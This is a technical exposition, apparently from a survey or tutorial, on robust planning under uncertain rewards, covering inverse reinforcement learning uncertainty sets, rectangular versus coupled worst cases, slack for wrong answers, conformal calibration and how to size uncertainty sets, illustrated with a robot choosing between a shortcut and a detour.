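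Kim and colleagues ran one test in a 20-by-20 gridworld with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured how far the best plan under the true reward fell short of optimal under the reward they recovered. The shortfall fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Kim and colleagues picked the reward in the set that most favoured the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy, instead of planning for the worst case. They did this partly to avoid useless candidates such as a constant reward, under which every plan is optimal.

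In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli propose planning with the centroid (average point) of a bounded part of the set. If θ lies between −12 and 0, the centroid is −6 and the robot takes the shortcut. This is less cautious than worst-case planning, but it gives no guarantee for the rewards at the edges.

An engineer who can change the environment may be able to get better demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects the dynamics under which to observe an expert. In the yard, if an optimal demonstrator takes the shortcut over a 20-step detour, then θ ≥ −10. If the engineer opens a gate that cuts the detour to 16 steps and the demonstrator still takes the shortcut, then θ ≥ −6.

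### When an answer is wrong

Each answer adds a half-space as a hard constraint, so one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true θ. Suppose the true θ is −15 and the designer carelessly says yes to crossing the patch to save 6 steps. The set now excludes −15, the robot takes the shortcut, and further inequalities can only remove more candidates. If the designer later refuses to cross the patch to save 8 steps, the constraints θ ≥ −6 and θ ≤ −8 leave the set empty, which is better because it reveals the mistake.

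Vayanos and colleagues repair this with slack variables. Each answer k may miss its inequality by an amount ε_k, and the total is limited:

$$w \cdot (\mu_a - \mu_b) \ge -\varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \varepsilon_k \le \Gamma.$$

The set is still a polytope, so the same planning methods apply. With the two contradictory answers, the set is non-empty when Γ is at least 2. For larger Γ, it runs from −6 − Γ to −8 + Γ, within the original bounds. The robot takes the shortcut if Γ is 3 and the detour if Γ is 5, so the engineer again has to choose the size of the set.

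If each option's value to the designer varies randomly with standard deviation σ, Vayanos and colleagues suggest

$$\Gamma = 2\sigma\sqrt{K}\;\text{erf}^{-1}(2p - 1)$$

for K answers and confidence p, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. For one answer at 95% confidence, this is 2.3σ. After a single yes to saving 6 steps, the robot therefore takes the shortcut if σ is 1 and the detour if σ is 2. The formula suits surveys of about ten questions, the length they have in mind. It lets errors in opposite directions cancel, but slack variables can't be negative, so they don't cancel. The slack needed can grow in proportion to K, while the budget grows only with √K. If the choices are close, the average slack needed can exceed the budget by about 100 questions.

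Slack works for hesitation between similar options, but not for a misunderstood question, which can produce an error of any size. The engineer can instead assume a limit on the number of wrong answers, as some earlier work does. If at most one of K answers is wrong, the planner takes the worst case over K + 1 polytopes, one that uses every answer and K that each leave out a different answer. Vayanos and colleagues consider this too conservative because it allows even very unlikely errors.

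Modeling answers as probabilistic, for example with the logistic model used earlier for comparisons, avoids the hard boundary. Starting from the normal posterior with standard deviation 4 and setting β = 1, a yes to saving 6 steps lowers the probability that θ is below −10 from 0.6% to about 0.005%. But the posterior's support is then unbounded again, so the planner needs a quantile or a tail average instead of the worst case.

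Demonstrations can mislead in the same way. If the true θ is −15, a demonstrator who takes the shortcut falls 5 short of optimal, and any ε below 5 excludes that value of θ. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while monitoring how well the learned reward performs and how badly it violates the inequalities. An engineer can also use conformal methods to calibrate the set's size on observed decisions.

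### One loose bound can decide the plan

An inequality can also be true but too weak. The worst case sits at a vertex, so one loose bound can change the plan even when all the others are tight. For example, if the engineer has set every other weight in the yard exactly but left the patch's lower bound at a default of −12, the robot takes the detour. The multipliers from the linear program show which bounds affect a plan's worst return. For the shortcut, the multiplier on the patch's lower bound is 1, so raising that bound by one raises the worst return by one. Tightening a bound with a multiplier of zero doesn't improve the plan's worst return.

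Regan and Boutilier used a similar idea to choose questions about whether the reward for a given state and action is at least a given number. They ranked plans by worst-case regret, which is often less cautious than worst-case return. If θ is between −12 and 0, the shortcut's return is at most 2 below that of the better route, while the detour's can be as much as 10 below, so a planner restricted to one route takes the shortcut.

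Their best strategy asked about rewards that were both uncertain and often collected, either by the current plan or by the plan that would beat it in the worst case. On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, it found a provably optimal plan after fewer than 100 yes-or-no questions on average, when 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the intervals, remained. A strategy that always split the widest interval left only 16% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly. In a larger problem about allocating computer servers, the best strategy asked about only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action, and regret was almost zero after 200 questions. The simulated users always answered correctly, so real users would probably have to be asked more questions, some of them repeated to catch mistakes.

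## One reward for the whole plan or a different one at each step

In the second yard, the designer agreed to cross one cell of each terrain to save nine steps, so the two terrains couldn't both be at their worst. The planner can use this only if a single candidate reward has to apply to the whole plan. Many planners instead take the minimum over the candidates separately at each step, because that problem is easier to solve. They then plan against a larger set of rewards than the engineer built, and the output doesn't show it.

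For a plan that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the two worst cases are

$$\min_{w \in W} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\right] \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \min_{w \in W} w \cdot \phi(s_t)\right].$$

With the minimum inside the sum, the adversary can use a different candidate for each cell. It can also use the same candidate throughout, so the per-step worst case is never higher than the whole-plan worst case.

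With one reward function for the whole plan, the rewards of the two strange cells on the second yard's 10-step path add up to −9 at worst. The path's worst return is therefore −19, which beats the 20-step detour. With a separate minimum at each step, the adversary takes the first cell's reward from the candidate (−8, −1) and the second cell's from (−1, −8). These rewards add up to −16, so the path's worst return is −26 and the robot takes the detour. No single candidate in the polygon gives the path a return that low.

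Separate minima also remove the benefit of hedging. Tossing a coin between two shortcuts, each crossing two cells of a different terrain, has a worst return of −19 when one reward function applies to the whole plan. With separate minima, the worst return is −26, the same as for either shortcut alone.

### The smallest rectangular set

A set of rewards is rectangular if the adversary can choose the reward of each state independently, and coupled if the choice in one state restricts the choice in another. Gadot and colleagues prove that, for any set of rewards, taking the minimum over the set at each step gives the worst case over the smallest rectangular set that contains it.

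The proof looks at dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from its reward and the values of the states that may follow. For a fixed plan π and a set 𝓡 of reward functions, the planner repeats the update

$$v(s) \leftarrow \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P^{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, v(s'),$$

where P^π(s′ | s) is the chance of moving from s to s′ under the plan. The minimum involves only the rewards in state s, so the update depends only on which rewards s can have under some candidate. Now combine every state's possible rewards freely with every other state's. The result is a rectangular set, and any rectangular set that contains 𝓡 must contain all of it. Each state has the same possible rewards as before, so the updates are identical and converge to the same values.

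For the polygon, the enlarged set is the square with both weights between −8 and 0. The inequality on the sum, which the engineer got by asking the designer a question, no longer has any effect. Enlarging an ellipsoid likewise discards the information about which weights vary together. Separate bounds on each terrain's weight still apply, because a set built only from such bounds is already rectangular when each cell has one terrain.

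With raw numerical features, allowing a different reward at each step can matter even if only one weight is uncertain. Suppose that weight lies between −4 and 4, and its feature is 1 in one cell and −1 in the next. The feature adds up to zero over the two cells, so the weight has no effect on the return. But taking the minimum separately in each cell subtracts 4 from the plan's return for each one.

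### How the penalty grows

Suppose a 10-step path crosses K unfamiliar terrains, one cell of each. Their nominal weights are 0, and the uncertainty set is a 2-norm ball of radius 4. With one reward for the whole plan, the penalty is 4√K. The smallest rectangular set that contains the ball allows every weight to be −4 at once, so the penalty is 4K.

| Unfamiliar terrains K | Worst return, one reward for the plan | Worst return, separate minima |
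|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14.0 | −14 |
| 2 | −15.7 | −18 |
| 3 | −16.9 | −22 |
| 6 | −19.8 | −34 |
| 9 | −22.0 | −46 |

Against a 20-step detour, the robot accepts up to six unfamiliar terrains with one reward and up to two with separate minima.

If the weights have independent normal posteriors with standard deviation 4, the path's return has a standard deviation of 4√K. The coupled penalty is always one standard deviation of the return, while the rectangular penalty, which uses separate minima, is √K standard deviations. Under the rectangular penalty, the chance that the true return falls below the stated worst case drops from 16% with one terrain to about 0.1% with nine. The same radius therefore makes the planner more cautious about routes that cross more terrains.

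The larger penalty would be right if all the weights rose and fell together, for example because one faulty sensor had distorted the evidence about every terrain. An engineer who suspects such a correlation can include it in an ellipsoid's covariance matrix. The penalty then grows with K only for the correlated terrains, and unrelated risks still partly cancel.

### Why separate minima did better in Lavaland

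In the preliminary comparison for Lavaland, however, taking a separate minimum at each step worked better than taking one for the whole plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to small samples, which seldom contain one candidate that is bad for every terrain. They tested every combination of two design choices, where to take the minimum and which features count as zero, and the first made the bigger difference.

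A single minimum can miss a danger. Suppose the planner has drawn three candidate reward functions for two unfamiliar terrains, and a 10-step path crosses one cell of each terrain.

| Candidate | θ₁ | θ₂ | Path's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | 6 | −16 |
| 2 | 2 | −5 | −13 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | −6 |

Candidate 1 heavily penalizes the first terrain but happens to give a bonus for the second, which offsets most of the penalty. With one candidate for the whole plan, the path's worst return is −16, so the robot takes it. Taking the minimum separately at each step combines −12 with −5 for a worst return of −27, so the robot takes the detour. In a larger sample, some candidate would probably have penalized the first terrain without giving a bonus for the second.

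If both weights have independent normal posteriors with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, a robot using 10 draws and a single minimum takes the detour in about 32% of runs. With separate minima, it does so in about 75% of runs. A single minimum would need about 35 draws to reach that rate. It is therefore plausible that enlarging the set can make up for having too few samples.

But the correction continues after the sample is large enough. With 1,000 draws, separate minima put the path's worst return at about −36, and a single minimum would need roughly 250,000 draws to get that low. The gap between the two methods widens with every extra terrain. An engineer who can draw more samples, or fit an ellipsoid to them, has better control over the robot's caution. Separate minima also can't protect against a danger that no sampled candidate penalizes.

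The main Lavaland experiment scored planners by how often they touched lava and didn't penalize needless detours. Extra caution looks good on that measure whatever its source, so the result is weak evidence for taking a separate minimum at each step when detours matter.

The other design choice is where to set each feature's zero, which can change the worst case. Adding a constant to a feature in every cell changes the reward per step by a different amount under each candidate. Each candidate still ranks routes of equal length in the same order, but worst-case planning may choose a different route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried setting the zero at the starting state, setting it at the average features of the training map, and subtracting a normalizing constant for each candidate. The training average worked best. They think this is because the test maps usually still had a route much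 like those in training, and they expect the best choice to vary from case to case.

### Direct comparisons

Gadot and colleagues compared coupled and rectangular sets on random problems with 5, 10 and 15 states, five actions and a discount factor of 0.99. The coupled planner used a single 2-norm ball around the whole reward table, and the rectangular planner used a separate ball of the same radius for each state. Both knew the transition probabilities and the nominal reward. Gadot and colleagues then drew 1,000 test rewards from a normal distribution in which the errors of different states were correlated, and averaged the worst 5% of each plan's returns. The coupled planner had the better average, and its results changed less when the radius was badly chosen.

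Giving both planners the same large radius favours the coupled planner, because a separate ball for each state makes a much bigger set. With 15 states, the furthest rewards in that set are √15 (about 3.9) times as far from the nominal reward as those in the coupled set. Gadot and colleagues repeated the test over a range of radii, which partly answers this objection. But their settings list only one random seed, so the comparison probably used very few random problems.

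Training a language model against a learned reward involves the same choice, with responses in place of steps. Developers who train several reward models often score a response by taking the lowest score from any of the models, or by using the variance penalty described earlier. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes these rules as applying to each pair of prompt and response separately. With the minimum, different reward models can therefore set the scores of different responses.

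Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, instead find one worst reward for the language model's whole policy. They take it from an ellipsoid around the weights of the reward model's last layer, and prove that this is less conservative than penalizing each response separately. As with √K and K, this is because the length of an average of vectors is never more than the average of their lengths, so uncertainties that point in different directions partly cancel.

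AdvPO was tested on summaries and on dialogues with an assistant, with GPT-4 and human labellers comparing the responses. Some of the comparisons were ties.

| AdvPO against | Summaries, wins and losses | Dialogues, wins and losses |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty on each response | 67% and 30% | 36% and 24.5% |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 74% and 17% | 36.5% and 30.5% |

AdvPO and the per-response version used the same estimate of uncertainty, but AdvPO also measured its reward relative to a set of reference responses. Removing these references made AdvPO much worse on summaries, so they may explain much of its lead on that task.

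### Computing the plan

Separate minima are popular because they work with ordinary planning software. The planner replaces each cell's reward with its lowest value in the sample and then solves a standard planning problem. Liampas does this with Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each state.

Dynamic programming works backwards from the end of a task, so it is valid only if the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the robot got there. A coupled set breaks this condition. Suppose that in the second yard, after the first strange cell, the robot can avoid the second strange cell by taking five extra steps.

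| Route | Worst return from the start |
|---|---|
| Cross both cells | −19 |
| Detour | −20 |
| Cross the first cell, bypass the second | −23 |

The robot plans to cross both cells. If it plans again after the first, considering only the terrain ahead, the reward for crossing the second cell could be −8 and the reward for the bypass is −5, so it takes the bypass. Its full route then has a lower worst return than the detour it rejected. To avoid this, the robot has to keep to its original plan or include the terrain it has already crossed in its calculations. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states in which the starting point matters in the same way. A robot that starts in the second state should always take the first action there, but if it is equally likely to start in either state, it should toss a coin to choose its action in the second.

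The linear programs for finite samples and polytopes avoid the problem because they choose all the visit frequencies together. Many other convex sets lead to convex programs that standard software can solve. For larger problems, the planner can use gradient steps. Halving the error then takes about twice as many steps, while under the guarantee that Gadot and colleagues cite for uncertain transition probabilities, it takes sixteen times as many.

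The preference for rectangular sets comes largely from work on uncertain transitions, where even finding the worst case of a single plan over a coupled set can be NP-hard. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that only rectangular sets work with dynamic programming in general. Some coupled sets also work if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but for each of these, some rectangular set gives every plan the same worst case. When rewards are uncertain and transitions are known, the return is linear in the reward, so planning over a coupled set needs a different algorithm but is not inherently hard.

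If the reward function stays fixed for the whole plan, a robot that sees its rewards as it earns them can also learn from them. In Grand-Clément's coin-toss example, the robot knows after one step which of the two actions earns the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises its guaranteed return from 5 to 9.5. If the set also contains the compromise reward function, which gives one half for either action, the guarantee falls back to 5. Adding compromises is therefore harmless only for a planner that doesn't learn from its rewards.

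### Limiting how many states can be bad at once

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes sets between the two extremes. Each state has a nominal reward and a range of possible ones, but at most D states may depart from their nominal values. With D = 0 the set contains only the nominal reward, and with D equal to the number of states it is rectangular.

Suppose the 10-step path in the second yard crosses two strange cells, each with a nominal weight of 0 and a lowest value of −8. The path's worst return is −18 if D = 1 and −26 if D = 2, so the robot takes the path only if it assumes that at most one of the cells is bad.

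When only the rewards are uncertain, Mannor and colleagues prove that the planner can find the best plan in polynomial time if it can minimize a linear function over each state's range. By the convex-hull fact, the planner can let every state depart by a fraction of its range, with the fractions adding up to at most D. If the ranges are intervals or polytopes, the planning problem becomes a linear program.

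They also give a formula for D. If states depart independently, and m is the expected number that do, then with probability at least 1 − δ the actual number is at most

$$m + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{3}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18\,m}{\ln(1/\delta)}}\right).$$

For 100 cells, each with a 2% chance of being bad, and δ = 5%, this gives 6.6, so D = 6 is enough. An exact calculation gives 5. The independence assumption fails if many cells have the same terrain, since they are then all bad or all harmless. In that case the engineer should count terrains instead of cells.

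In a second version, the adversary decides as the robot moves, and the robot sees each departure after it happens. The planner then adds the number of departures left, d, to the state. When only rewards are uncertain, the value with t marking the current step is

$$v_t(s, d) = \max_a \min\left\{ r_0(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[v_{t+1}(s', d)\right],\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}_s} r(s, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[v_{t+1}(s', d - 1)\right] \right\},$$

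where r₀ is the nominal reward and 𝓡_s the range for state s. At d = 0 only the first term remains. Dynamic programming works again, at the price of D + 1 copies of every state. This version is more cautious for the same D, because the adversary can wait to see where the robot goes before using up a departure.

Mannor and colleagues tested it on a simulated shop that ordered stock for 100 days. About 10 customers came on a normal day, but on rare rush days 20 came at once. Over 100,000 simulated runs, a planner with D near the expected number of rush days did about as well as one that knew the probability of a rush day. Planners with D = 0 and D = 100 did worse.

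Unlike a shopkeeper, who can tell when there has been a rush, a robot that has just crossed an unfamiliar patch of ground usually can't tell whether its designer minded. The version in which the bad states are chosen in advance is therefore generally the better fit for uncertain rewards.

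## Setting the size of the set

Every construction requires the engineer to choose a number, such as a radius, a tail fraction or a sample count. In the yard, changing this number alone can change the route. The engineer can derive it from the amount of data, calibrate it on recorded decisions, or test it on simulated designers. The engineer can also work backwards from the plan to find the size at which the plan changes.

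### A radius from the amount of data

Suppose the designer gives n independent reports on θ, the weight of the unfamiliar patch. Each report is correct on average and lies between −12 and 12. Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing else about the errors, gives an interval around the average report that contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ. Its radius is

$$24\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

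For 95% confidence, the radius is 32.6/√n. If the engineer knows that the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 4, a radius of 7.8/√n is enough.

| Reports | Hoeffding radius | Radius for normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Both radii shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of reports, as statistical radii usually do. But it takes about 17 times as many reports to make the Hoeffding radius as small as the other. If ten reports average zero, the robot takes the detour with the Hoeffding radius and the shortcut with the other.

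The Hoeffding radius is loose because it must hold for every possible pattern of errors. In the worst pattern, half the reports are at −12 and half at 12, which gives a standard deviation of 12 instead of 4. If several weights are uncertain, the engineer usually also divides the permitted 5% among them, which widens each interval further.

Behzadian and colleagues measured how much such bounds lower the guaranteed return in decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities. They compared sets sized by posterior quantiles with sets sized by a Hoeffding-type bound, both with optimized shapes. The table shows how far the guaranteed return fell below the best return under the average model, as a share of that best return.

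| Problem | Posterior quantiles | Hoeffding-type bound |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 0.41 | 1.05 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.12 | 0.77 |

A version based on Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance, made little difference. Behzadian and colleagues conclude that bounds that don't use a prior are generally useful only with quite large samples. The comparison makes the posterior quantiles look slightly better than they are, because their guarantee depends on the prior being right.

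A faster rate is possible when decisions contain no errors. Fatemi, Maskan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Noiseless Inverse Optimization*, study an expert who always chooses the best action under d unknown weights. They fit weights that explain all T recorded decisions. With probability at least 1 − β, the share of new situations in which the expert's action is not among the best under the fitted weights is at most

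$$\frac{2}{T}\left(d + \ln\frac{1}{\beta}\right).$$

With nine weights, 1,000 decisions and β = 5%, the error is 2.4%. Halving it takes only twice as many decisions. Fatemi and colleagues prove that fitted weights of this kind can't improve on the d/T rate in general.

However, this bound limits wrong decisions, not errors in the weights, so it can't serve as a radius. If unfamiliar ground appears in one situation in a thousand, its fitted weight can be badly wrong with almost no effect on the error rate. The bound also counts a tie as a success. Fatemi and colleagues give an example in which the fitted weights have an error rate of zero but give the same score to a whole range of actions, including ones the expert would reject.

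### Calibrating on held-out decisions

An engineer can set the size without a formula by keeping some recorded decisions out of the fitting and measuring how large the set must be to explain them. *Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) presents a method for this. It combines inverse optimization, which fits the weights of a decision problem to decisions people have made, with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses errors on held-out data to build sets with guaranteed coverage.

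The method has four steps:

1. Split the recorded decisions at random into a training set and a calibration set of N decisions.
2. Estimate a centre ŵ from the training set. One option is to choose the weights under which the training decisions fall least short of optimal on average.
3. For each calibration decision, find the weight vector closest in angle to ŵ that makes the decision optimal. Record the angle, which is zero if ŵ itself explains the decision.
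4. Sort the angles from smallest to largest. For a confidence level γ, take the angle at position τ = ⌈γ(N + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Call the chosen angle α. With ŵ scaled to length 1, the uncertainty set is the cone-shaped bundle of directions

$$W = \{\, w : \|w\| = 1, \; w \cdot \hat{w} \ge \cos\alpha \,\}.$$

Step 3 is manageable because the weights that make a decision optimal in a linear program form a cone with flat sides, as *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves. Finding the nearest point in such a cone is a convex problem. Each calibration decision has its own small problem, so a computer can solve them in parallel.

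By the coverage theorem, the set contains some weight vector that makes the next decision optimal with probability at least γ, for any γ up to N/(N + 1). The proof treats the next decision as one more member of the calibration set. If all N + 1 decisions come independently from the same source, the new angle is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 angles. The chance that it ranks τ or lower is therefore at least τ/(N + 1), which is at least γ. The argument needs no prior and no model of people's errors, and it works even if the centre is a poor estimate, though the angles are then larger.

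### Ten decisions in the yard

Suppose the training decisions put the centre at θ = 0. In each of ten held-out decisions, the designer either crossed one patch to save some number of steps, s, or refused to. Crossing means θ ≥ −s, which is consistent with θ = 0. Refusing means θ ≤ −s, so the value closest to the centre that explains a refusal is θ = −s.

An angle depends on the units of the features, so we measure walking in tens of steps. The weights are then (−10, θ), and the angle from the centre is arctan(|θ|/10).

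| Held-out decision | Nearest θ | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Four crossings, to save 2, 3, 5 and 8 steps | 0 | 0° |
| Refused to save 1 step | −1 | 5.7° |
| Refused to save 2 steps | −2 | 11.3° |
| Refused to save 3 steps | −3 | 16.7° |
| Refused to save 4 steps | −4 | 21.8° |
| Refused to save 6 steps | −6 | 31.0° |
| Refused to save 12 steps | −12 | 50.2° |

Rescaling each candidate so that a step again has a reward of −1 turns the angle into a range for θ.

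| Confidence | Position in the sorted list | Range of θ | Shortcut's worst return | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 | −2 to 2 | −12 | Shortcut |
| 80% | 9 | −6 to 6 | −16 | Shortcut |
| 90% | 10 | −12 to 12 | −22 | Detour |

At 90% confidence, a single refusal determines the route. A 95% set can't be built from the current data because its size would be set by the 11th angle in the ranking, and there are only ten. A 95% set requires at least 19 held-out decisions.

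The rescaling matters because max-min planning compares returns across candidates. Lin and colleagues instead keep every candidate at length 1. In the yard, this scaling gives the detour a worst return of −2 and the shortcut a worst return no lower than −1.41, so the robot takes the shortcut at any confidence level. The coverage theorem holds with either scale because rescaling a candidate doesn't change which decisions it explains.

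The stated confidence is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With ten decisions and 80% confidence, the actual coverage has up to a 15% chance of being below 70%. With 200 decisions and 90% confidence, it usually lies between about 86% and 94%. Lin and colleagues' own bound for a particular calibration set is much weaker. With 200 decisions, it guarantees only that the coverage is within 52 percentage points of the target, and narrowing this to 5 points would take about 43,000 decisions.

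Chen and colleagues build a similar set from held-out data, but want high confidence in the coverage of the particular set they get. They therefore raise the quantile by a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where m is the number of held-out cases and δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 95% coverage with δ = 5%, this takes at least 738 cases, compared with 19 for a guarantee that holds only on average. The margin is large because it covers every possible threshold at once. Simply taking the largest of 59 distances gives the same guarantee, by the sample-size formula for a fixed plan, though usually with a larger set.

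Coverage here means that the set explains the next decision, and a set can do that without containing the true reward. Suppose the true θ is −15, but none of the recorded choices offered a saving of more than 5 steps, so the designer refused every time. A centre at θ = −5 explains all the refusals, so every angle is zero and the set contains only −5. That set will also explain every similar future decision, so its coverage is 100%. But a robot planning with it takes the shortcut, which has a true return of −25.

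### Results on routes and knapsacks

Lin and colleagues tested the method with simulated people on two problems, finding the shortest path through a network with 120 unknown costs and choosing which of ten items of unknown value to pack within a weight limit (a knapsack problem). Each of the 1,000 people saw a distorted version of the true weights, with each weight multiplied by a random factor between one half and two, plus some noise. The method used 60% of the decisions for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The comparison method fitted a single estimate to the training and calibration decisions together.

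The table shows how much the robust decisions reduced the average shortfall from the best decision, over a range of confidence levels and ten repetitions.

| Problem | Reduction under the true weights | Reduction under each person's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 20.1–30.4% | 15.0–23.2% |
| Knapsack | 40.3–57.0% | 13.5–20.1% |

Performance improved quickly as the confidence level rose from 0 to about 50%, then levelled off or got slightly worse. Beyond 50%, the set has to grow to account for the people with the most distorted views, which doesn't help the average decision. An engineer who sets the level at 95% out of habit may therefore make the planner more cautious without improving its average result.

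The method also needs enough data for both training and calibration. With 160 decisions in total, it was no better than the single estimate in the shortest-path problem. With larger datasets, adding decisions to the calibration set generally helped more than adding them to the training set.

Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. In an example by Lin and colleagues, people choose between two options, one of which has a penalty u times as large as the other's under the true weights. A few people pick the worse option. With enough data, a standard fitting method converges to weights that make the two options equal, so the planner chooses at random among them and everything in between. The average loss is 0.35 when u is 2 and 35 when u is 100. Planning against any set of directions within a fixed angle of the estimate reduces the loss to zero, as long as the angle is below 90°.

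Lin and colleagues also prove limits on how far the robust decision can fall short of the best one, but only for a set that explains the next decision with certainty. At 90% confidence, the theorem doesn't limit the loss in the other 10% of cases. The research institute Mila describes a follow-up by the same three researchers that applies the method to recommendations people may ignore. In a simulation of food delivery in Toronto, the method substantially improved couriers' estimated willingness to follow the recommendations, with comparable delivery times.

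### Simulated designers with known rewards

Nobody can check whether the set contains a real designer's true reward, but the engineer can test set sizes on simulated designers. For each test, the engineer draws a true reward, generates the evidence such a designer would produce, builds the set and plans. The engineer then records whether the set contains the true reward, whether the plan's true return is at least its stated worst return, and how far the plan falls short of the best one. Repeating this for several sizes lets the engineer compare them. Petrik and Russel counted violations in this way, and Liu and colleagues chose their correlation by comparing results in simulation.

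Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, tested 95% credible regions for the weights behind simulated decisions. They ran 100 simulations in each of 40 settings, with between 50 and 1,000 decisions per simulation. The regions contained the true weights in 93% to 99% of runs, depending on the setting. Regions with exactly 95% coverage would usually contain them in 91% to 99% of 100 runs. In one set of linear problems, the posterior's typical angular spread fell from 43° with 50 decisions to 3° with 1,000. In problems with curved constraints, where each decision reveals more about the weights, it fell from 11° to 4°. One of their two samplers solves every decision problem again at each step and took up to 23 hours with 1,000 decisions.

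This test checks the computation but not the assumptions, since the simulated people made exactly the kind of errors the model assumes. A useful test therefore also includes designers who don't fit the model, such as the erratic expert for whom Brown and Niekum's limits on regret were often too low.

In the yard, we can compare the average regret of the two routes, in steps, under four populations of simulated designers.

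| Simulated designers | Average regret, shortcut | Average regret, detour |
|---|---|---|
| θ normal, standard deviation 4 | 0.008 | 10.0 |
| θ Student's t, standard deviation 4 | 0.06 | 10.1 |
| As in the first row, but 3% have lava near −50 | 1.2 | 9.7 |
| As in the first row, but 3% have lava near −1,000 | 29.7 | 9.7 |

An engineer who chooses the size by average regret would pick one that allows the shortcut in the first three cases and one that rules it out in the fourth. The choice depends on how bad the rarest simulated designers consider the patch, so the engineer has to decide that before the test can help set the size.

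Zhou and Zhu (2025), in *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control*, extend conformal calibration to regret. Their method, CREME, takes a family of sets of increasing size and estimates two quantities for each size: how often the true outcome falls outside the set, and the average regret of the resulting plan. If the average loss over n calibration cases is L̄ and no loss can exceed B, the estimate is

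$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\bar{L} + \frac{B}{n+1}.$$

The second term allows for the next case being as bad as possible. If the average regret is 2 steps and the maximum is 40, the estimate is 5.8 steps with 9 calibration cases and 2.4 with 99. Averaged over calibration sets, the estimate is at least the true expected loss. Computing regret requires the true reward for each calibration case, so for reward uncertainty the method suits simulated designers better than recorded decisions.

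The guarantee applies to a size chosen in advance. An engineer who compares all the estimates and picks the most attractive one tends to pick a size that did well on the calibration cases by chance. Zhou and Zhu therefore split those cases in two. The engineer chooses the size using the first half, then reports the estimates from the second half.

Tests of CREME covered linear programming, stock ordering, investment and shortest-path problems. Three standard methods designed for 95% coverage seldom missed the true outcome, but their plans had high regret. When the engineer stated in advance how to trade coverage against regret, CREME found set sizes close to the best for that preference.

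### The size at which the plan changes

An engineer can also start with the plan. The break-even size is the smallest set at which the plan changes. Suppose that for an ellipsoid, plan A has the higher mean return m and the larger standard deviation s, and plan B is the cautious alternative. Their worst returns are equal at a radius of

$$\kappa^* = \frac{m_A - m_B}{s_A - s_B}.$$

For the yard, this is (−10 + 20)/(4 − 0) = 2.5 standard deviations. With more than two plans, the engineer can solve the planning problem at several radii and note where the chosen plan changes.

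The table lists the break-even sizes for the yard, assuming the posterior for θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 and is either normal or Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

| Construction | Break-even size, normal | Break-even size, Student's t |
|---|---|---|
| Interval or ellipsoid | 2.5 standard deviations | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Lowest of N posterior samples | About 111 samples | About 61 samples |
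| Quantile of the return | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Tail average (CVaR) | 1.6% | 3.7% |
| KL ball | 3.125 nats | Any radius above zero |
| Norm or Wasserstein ball around θ = 0 | Distance of 10 | Distance of 10 |

The sample count is the number of samples at which half of all runs lead to the detour. For the quantile and the tail average, smaller percentages are more cautious.

All six entries in a column give the shortcut the same worst return, −20, so the engineer can use them to convert between constructions. For example, under a normal posterior, a worst return z standard deviations below the mean corresponds to a KL radius of z²/2. The next table applies this conversion to some common settings.

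| Setting | Standard deviations below the mean | Posterior samples | Tail average | KL radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 1.64 | 14 | 12.5% | 1.35 nats |
| 95% interval | 1.96 | 27 | 6.4% | 1.92 nats |
| Average of the worst 5% | 2.06 | 35 | 5% | 2.13 nats |
| Lowest of 1,000 samples | 3.20 | 1,000 | 0.18% | 5.11 nats |

A planner that takes the minimum over 1,000 samples is thus about as cautious as one that averages the worst 0.18% of outcomes. Few engineers would deliberately choose such a small tail fraction. An engineer replacing this planner with a tail average can start from 0.18% to keep the old behaviour, then decide whether that much caution is sensible.

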